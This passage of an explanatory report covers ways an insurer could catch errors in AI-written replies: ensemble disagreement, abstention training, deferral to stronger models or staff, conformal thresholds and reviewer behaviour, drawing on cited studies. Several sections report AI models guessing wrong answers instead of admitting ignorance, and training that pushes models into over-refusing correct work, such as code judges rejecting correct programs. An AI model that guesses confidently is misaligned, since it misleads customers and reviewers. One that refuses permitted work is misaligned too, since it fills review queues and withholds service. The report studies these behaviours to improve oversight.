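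### A fixed number of checks

Most offices cannot hire more staff each time the score flags more replies. Suppose the insurer's improved model now gets only 800 of 10,000 replies wrong, and staff can still check 1,000.

| How staff choose the 1,000 replies | Errors found | Errors left among 9,000 | Error rate of unchecked replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 80 | 720 | 8.0% |
| By a score that puts 40% of errors in its top tenth | 320 | 480 | 5.3% |
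| By a perfect score | 800 | 0 | 0% |

The checks cost £5,000 either way. Random checking prevents £8,000 of losses, and checking guided by the imperfect score prevents £32,000. Even with that score, an unchecked reply costs an average of £5.33 in expected losses, slightly more than a check, so the office has too few reviewers at these prices.

Now suppose that the score comes from an ensemble and that all members confidently agree on 30% of the errors, or 240. A disagreement score ranks these last. If it ranked the other 560 errors perfectly, staff would find all of them and have 440 checks left, but using those on a random sample of the remaining replies would find only about 11 more. Staff would therefore find at most a little over 70% of the errors, however good the score is on everything else. The true share of unanimous errors depends on the ensemble. It was about 10% in Kohli's panel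 of nine separately developed models and is probably higher for copies of one model.

The insurer can measure this share only by checking some replies on which the members agree. Suppose they agree on 7,000 replies, and staff find seven errors in a random sample of 200. The error rate among unanimous replies is then about 3.5%, with a 95% interval from roughly 1.4% to 7%, or between 100 and 500 errors in the 7,000 replies. These random checks would replace 200 checks at the bottom of the ranked list, which might have found up to 64 errors. Ten batches would narrow the interval to about 2.7% to 4.4% if the model and the questions stayed the same. Without any random checks, the office would see no errors among unanimous replies, even if there were many.

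### What a shift does to a fixed threshold

A fixed threshold may no longer match the number of replies staff can check when the questions change. Suppose the insurer flags every reply with disagreement above a set level, which selects 10% of routine replies. After the flood, 2,000 of the 10,000 questions concern business interruption, and 35% of the replies to those exceed the threshold. Staff receive 800 flags on routine questions and 700 on the new ones, and the total of 1,500 is 500 more than they can check. They would do better to check the 1,000 replies with the highest scores.

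In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) measured how a threshold performs when the questions change. They had Qwen3-14B answer short factual questions and scored its answers with the probability-of-truth prompt. They calibrated this score on 500 TriviaQA questions and released an answer only if its calibrated probability was above 65%. They then applied the same calibration and threshold to the search-engine questions in NQ-Open.

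| Share of all questions | TriviaQA | NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld | 59.8% | 78.8% |
| Released and right | 31.0% | 7.8% |
| Released and wrong | 9.2% | 13.4% |

The score reacted to the new questions, since the system withheld about a third more answers, but the system also released more wrong answers. Each released answer was supposed to have at least a 65% chance of being right, yet only 37% of those released on NQ-Open were right.

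Strict grading makes both columns look worse than they should. The automatic grader accepted only answers that matched a reference list. A person who reviewed 150 responses with AI assistance accepted 40 that the grader had marked wrong. The 150 responses were not a representative sample, so they cannot be used to correct the whole table.

### Training a model to abstain

A test that gives zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know" rewards guessing. Terven and colleagues use a score that removes this incentive. With a required confidence of τ, a right answer earns 1 − τ points, a wrong one loses τ, and abstaining earns nothing. A model that is right with probability p averages p − τ points by answering, so it should answer only when p is above τ. At the insurer's costs, τ is 0.95, so a right answer earns 0.05 points and a wrong one loses 0.95.

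They tried two ways of improving on the calibrated filter. The first used reinforcement learning with this score to teach the model when to abstain. The second left the model's answers unchanged and trained a selector, a LoRA adapter, on 8,000 answers marked right or wrong, so that it could decide which answers to release. The table averages results at thresholds of 65% and 85%. The reinforcement learning row shows the variant that scored best on TriviaQA.

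| Method | TriviaQA, answered | TriviaQA, errors among answers | NQ-Open, answered | NQ-Open, errors among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated filter | 20.2% | 23.0% | 10.7% | 63.6% |
| Reinforcement learning | 27.6% | 22.1% | 10.0% | 48.5% |
| Learned selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 9.5% | 43.0% |

On TriviaQA the selector answered more questions and made fewer errors. On NQ-Open it raised the AUROC from 0.648 to 0.787, but its average score was −0.012, lower than the zero a system would have scored by refusing every question. An overseer could not have learned this from the AUROC alone. After the person's corrections the average was −0.004, too close to zero to tell whether answering was worthwhile.

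The changes to reinforcement learning gave inconsistent results across three random seeds. One likely reason is that the algorithm samples eight replies to a question and reinforces those that score above the others. If all eight are answers, a higher penalty for errors shifts every reward by the same amount, so the comparison between replies doesn't change. A model that abstains 5% of the time will abstain at least once in only about a third of these groups, and in the rest the penalty doesn't help it learn when to abstain.

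Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, work out which way such training will push a model. Suppose the model gets a reward of b for "I don't know" and r for a right answer, and is right with probability p when it answers. Its average reward for answering is pr, so training should favour answering when pr is greater than b. They tested this on school mathematics with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that was right on 70% of the problems it answered. With r set to 1, the model should keep answering as long as the reward for "I don't know" is below about 0.70. No run below that threshold stopped answering. When the reward for "I don't know" was high enough, the model ended up answering at most a fifth of new problems.

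This is Chow's comparison using the model's average success rate, but an overseer wants a separate comparison for each question. A training update on one problem also changes how the model responds to others, so the model can learn a general habit of answering or refusing.

In the same paper, two small models judged whether programs were correct and earned a reward for flagging a bug only if they gave an input that exposed it. When the expected reward for flagging was three times the reward for answering "correct", the models accepted only 45% and 52% of correct programs. When it was twice the reward, they did about as well as before training. Rewarding flags too heavily would therefore fill a software team's review queue with correct code.

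### Abstaining when predictions disagree

None of these methods used an ensemble. Terven and colleagues trained three selectors from different seeds but scored each one separately, so they did not use the disagreement between them. Manchingal and colleagues provide the clearest case of using an internal ensemble, made of five adapters, to decide when to abstain. They treat the adapters' different settings as choices that the data cannot settle, so the system abstains when its answer depends on an arbitrary choice in fine-tuning. That is a reasonable ground for doubt, but it gives little information about errors that come from pretraining. Hamidieh and colleagues compared separately developed models, which also helped with abstention, but mostly when the system withheld many answers.

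*Probability Contracts* (2026) compares disagreement with confidence more directly, using two kinds of probability report from a single model. It tested keeping the answers on which the two reports differed least against keeping the same number of answers chosen by highest average confidence or at random. Disagreement did better than random choice in two of four model configurations and better than confidence in only one, where the average loss was 0.173 for disagreement, 0.179 for confidence and 0.223 for random choice. Averaged confidence therefore remains the baseline to beat, as it was for image classifiers.

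Another of its measurements shows how a score can relate differently to wrong answers and to bad decisions about whether to answer. The system could reject a question for a penalty of 0.10, and the researchers tested whether high disagreement predicted when its choice to answer or reject would be bad. The AUROC was between 0.14 and 0.35, so disagreement was usually lower when the choice was bad. This is probably because two conflicting reports average out to a middling probability, which leads the system to reject the question, often correctly. The figures do not mean that answers are more likely to be right when disagreement is high.

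### How often current models guess

Commercial assistants already decide for themselves whether to answer. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a test of this at the testing firm Artificial Analysis, with 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version, reports what the firm calls a hallucination rate:

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + refusals).

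The most capable models are not the ones that guess least. Artificial Analysis measures guessing as the share of the questions a model failed to get right on which it gave a wrong answer instead of admitting ignorance. In October 2026, its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported a rate of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In November, its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol.

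Whether guessing matters depends on what wrong answers and human review cost. The firm also publishes accuracy and a net score (right answers minus wrong ones), which together give the approximate number of right, wrong and unanswered questions per 100. The last two columns show what the insurer would pay if each wrong answer cost £100 and a person handled each unanswered question for £5 or £30.

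| Model | Right | Wrong | Refused or partial | Cost at £5 | Cost at £30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | £450 | £1,700 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | £650 | £1,600 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 9 | £1,250 | £1,450 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | £1,800 | £2,250 |

The least accurate of the four models costs least when a person's time is cheap, but the most accurate costs least when a person has to research the answer from scratch for £30. The questions test recall, so the counts would differ for replies written with the policy text in the prompt.

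A low hallucination rate also doesn't show that a model refuses the right questions. A model that refused every question would have a rate of zero, and LFM3-1.7B, a small model, has one of the lowest rates on the list, at 8%. To test how well each model chooses which questions to refuse, researchers would have to make it answer the ones it refused and count the wrong answers.

### Passing answers to another model or a person

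A cascade sends the questions a first model is least sure about to a second, usually stronger model. This helps only if the second model does better on those questions. Chow's rule then needs another term for the cost of the second opinion's errors. Suppose a specialist charges £5 and is wrong 2% of the time. The insurer should refer a question to the specialist when £100 × p is more than £5 + £2, which means p is above 7%. For a trainee who charges the same but is wrong 15% of the time, p has to be above 20%.

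*Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) shows how little a second model may add. A small model trained for the task was right on 92.7% of 1,218 questions, and Gemma 4 31B, a larger general-purpose model, was right on 87.5%. From these figures and the reported overlap one can work out the following counts:

| | Gemma right | Gemma wrong |
|---|---|---|
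| Small model right | 1,029 | 100 |
| Small model wrong | 37 | 52 |

Even a perfect rule for choosing which questions to pass on could correct only 37 of the small model's 89 errors, which would raise accuracy to 95.7%. A poor rule could lower accuracy, because there were 100 questions that only the small model got right. In a related test, passing on a tenth of the questions lowered accuracy from 94.1% to 92.9% for a version trained on more data. A version for questions about medical research papers improved slightly, from 79.6% to 80.0%. The comparison included passing on the questions the small model was least confident about, but a better uncertainty score could not have corrected more than 37 errors.

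A weaker second model can still help if it makes different mistakes. *L2D-Clinical* (2026) paired BERT, an older and much smaller language model, with a large one to classify clinical text. In a task on harmful drug effects, BERT had an F1 score of 0.911 and the large model 0.765, but passing selected cases to the large model improved the result. The large model recognised cautiously worded statements that BERT missed. In another task, the system passed 16.8% of cases to the large model and reached an F1 of 0.980, the best of the methods compared.

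*L2D-Clinical* uses learning to defer, in which a separate rule learns from past cases when the second opinion is likely to be better. BERT's uncertainty is only one of the rule's inputs. This aim differs from ranking errors, because the most doubtful cases may be ones that nobody gets right. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) lists related methods that choose among several experts, handle experts who were absent during training, or guide deferral in healthcare. To use such a rule, the insurer would need records of how accurate its staff are on each kind of question.

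A second model helps most when it is right where the first is wrong, a principle that *The Best Second Opinion Is Right Where the Primary Is Wrong* (2026) applies to models that label names and other phrases in text. The paper also reports that quality varied strongly between languages, so thresholds tuned on English may protect speakers of other languages less well. An insurer that set its threshold using English replies should recheck it before using it for Polish ones.

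### What conformal methods guarantee

Conformal methods choose a threshold from checked examples in a way that limits the error rate. Suppose the insurer has 399 checked replies and wants no more than 5% of all future replies to be both sent and wrong. It proceeds as follows:

1. Score all 399 replies with any uncertainty measure.
2. For each possible threshold, count the wrong replies that the system would have sent.
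3. Add one to the count, as an allowance for the next reply, and divide by 400.
4. Choose the most permissive threshold at which the result, and the result at every stricter threshold, is at most 5%. Here that means no more than 19 wrong replies sent.

The next reply then has at most a 5% chance of being sent and wrong, on average over possible sets of checked replies. This limit holds even if the score is uncalibrated or uninformative, but a better score, whether or not it comes from an ensemble, lets the system send more replies. If 8% of replies are wrong, a system using a random score could send only about 62% of all replies and stay within the limit. With the score in the budget example, it could send 90%, since 480 errors in 10,000 replies is 4.8%.

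Terven and colleagues point out that this limit differs from the error rate among the replies the system sends. For 10,000 replies, a 5% limit lets the system send up to 500 wrong ones. That is about 5.6% of the replies sent if the system sends 9,000, but half if it sends only 1,000.

Disagreement does not reveal errors that all members share. In the budget example, 240 of the 10,000 replies (2.4%) are wrong and unanimous. If the insurer wanted a limit of 2% and ranked replies by disagreement alone, it could meet that limit only by withholding every reply, because unanimous replies all have the same score.

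The guarantee also requires that new questions come from the same source as the checked ones, or at least that their order makes no difference. Terven and colleagues' filter was not a conformal method, but its results illustrate the risk when the source changes. On TriviaQA it let through wrong answers to 9.2% of all questions, which would have satisfied a 10% limit, but with the same threshold on NQ-Open it let through 13.4%. Likewise, a threshold the insurer set before the flood would carry no guarantee afterwards. The guarantee also does not apply to each subject separately, so a 5% average could consist of 2% on burst pipes and 20% on business interruption.

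### What people do with flags

An AUROC measures only the ranking, but the benefit to customers depends on whether reviewers recognise the errors they see. In the budget example, the score sent staff 320 errors. If they recognise 80% of them, they correct 256. If a better score sent them 400 errors, but they were now hurried or too trusting and recognised only 60%, they would correct 240.

Confident wording may lower that recognition rate. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that people relied on answers containing expressions of certainty 65% of the time, averaged across languages. The paper multiplies this rate by how often a model is wrong while sounding certain to get the probability that someone relies on a confident error. For GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, this probability was nearly 10%. The insurer's reviewers, unlike ordinary users,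 can check a reply against the policy, but they might still spend less time checking a firmly worded one.

In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied people who had to check long AI-written texts. They first asked 12 people to mark doubtful passages in biographies, accounts of events and scientific explanations. Participants were suspicious of both very precise details and vague statements. Those who knew little about a subject tended to doubt whole passages, and several found it hard to decide how much text to mark. A high disagreement score for a ten-sentence reply would still leave the reviewer to work out which parts are doubtful.

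The U-Lens system gathers doubtful material into a ranked list of points to inspect, with an explanation and suggested actions for each. In the main trial, 18 people used both U-Lens and a display of ordinary confidence cues, and could do only a limited amount of checking. With U-Lens, they checked more efficiently, divided their effort better and reported a lower workload.

That is encouraging for an office that can make 1,000 checks. But the study had a small sample of 18 people, and it compared only two ways of presenting uncertainty. It therefore doesn't show how much either display helped compared with none, or whether flags based on ensemble disagreement would have helped people find more errors than flags based on one model's confidence.

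The abstention and deferral results above, including those on clinical text and code, come from benchmark questions and labelled datasets, so they do not measure what happened to patients or to software in use. To test whether an internal ensemble helps its reviewers, the insurer could randomly divide a batch of replies into three groups and have staff check the same number in each. The insurer would pick the replies to check at random in the first group, by one model's confidence in the second and by ensemble disagreement in the third, without telling staff which method it had used. It would then count the errors staff corrected in each group and have a second team read a random sample of the unchecked replies.
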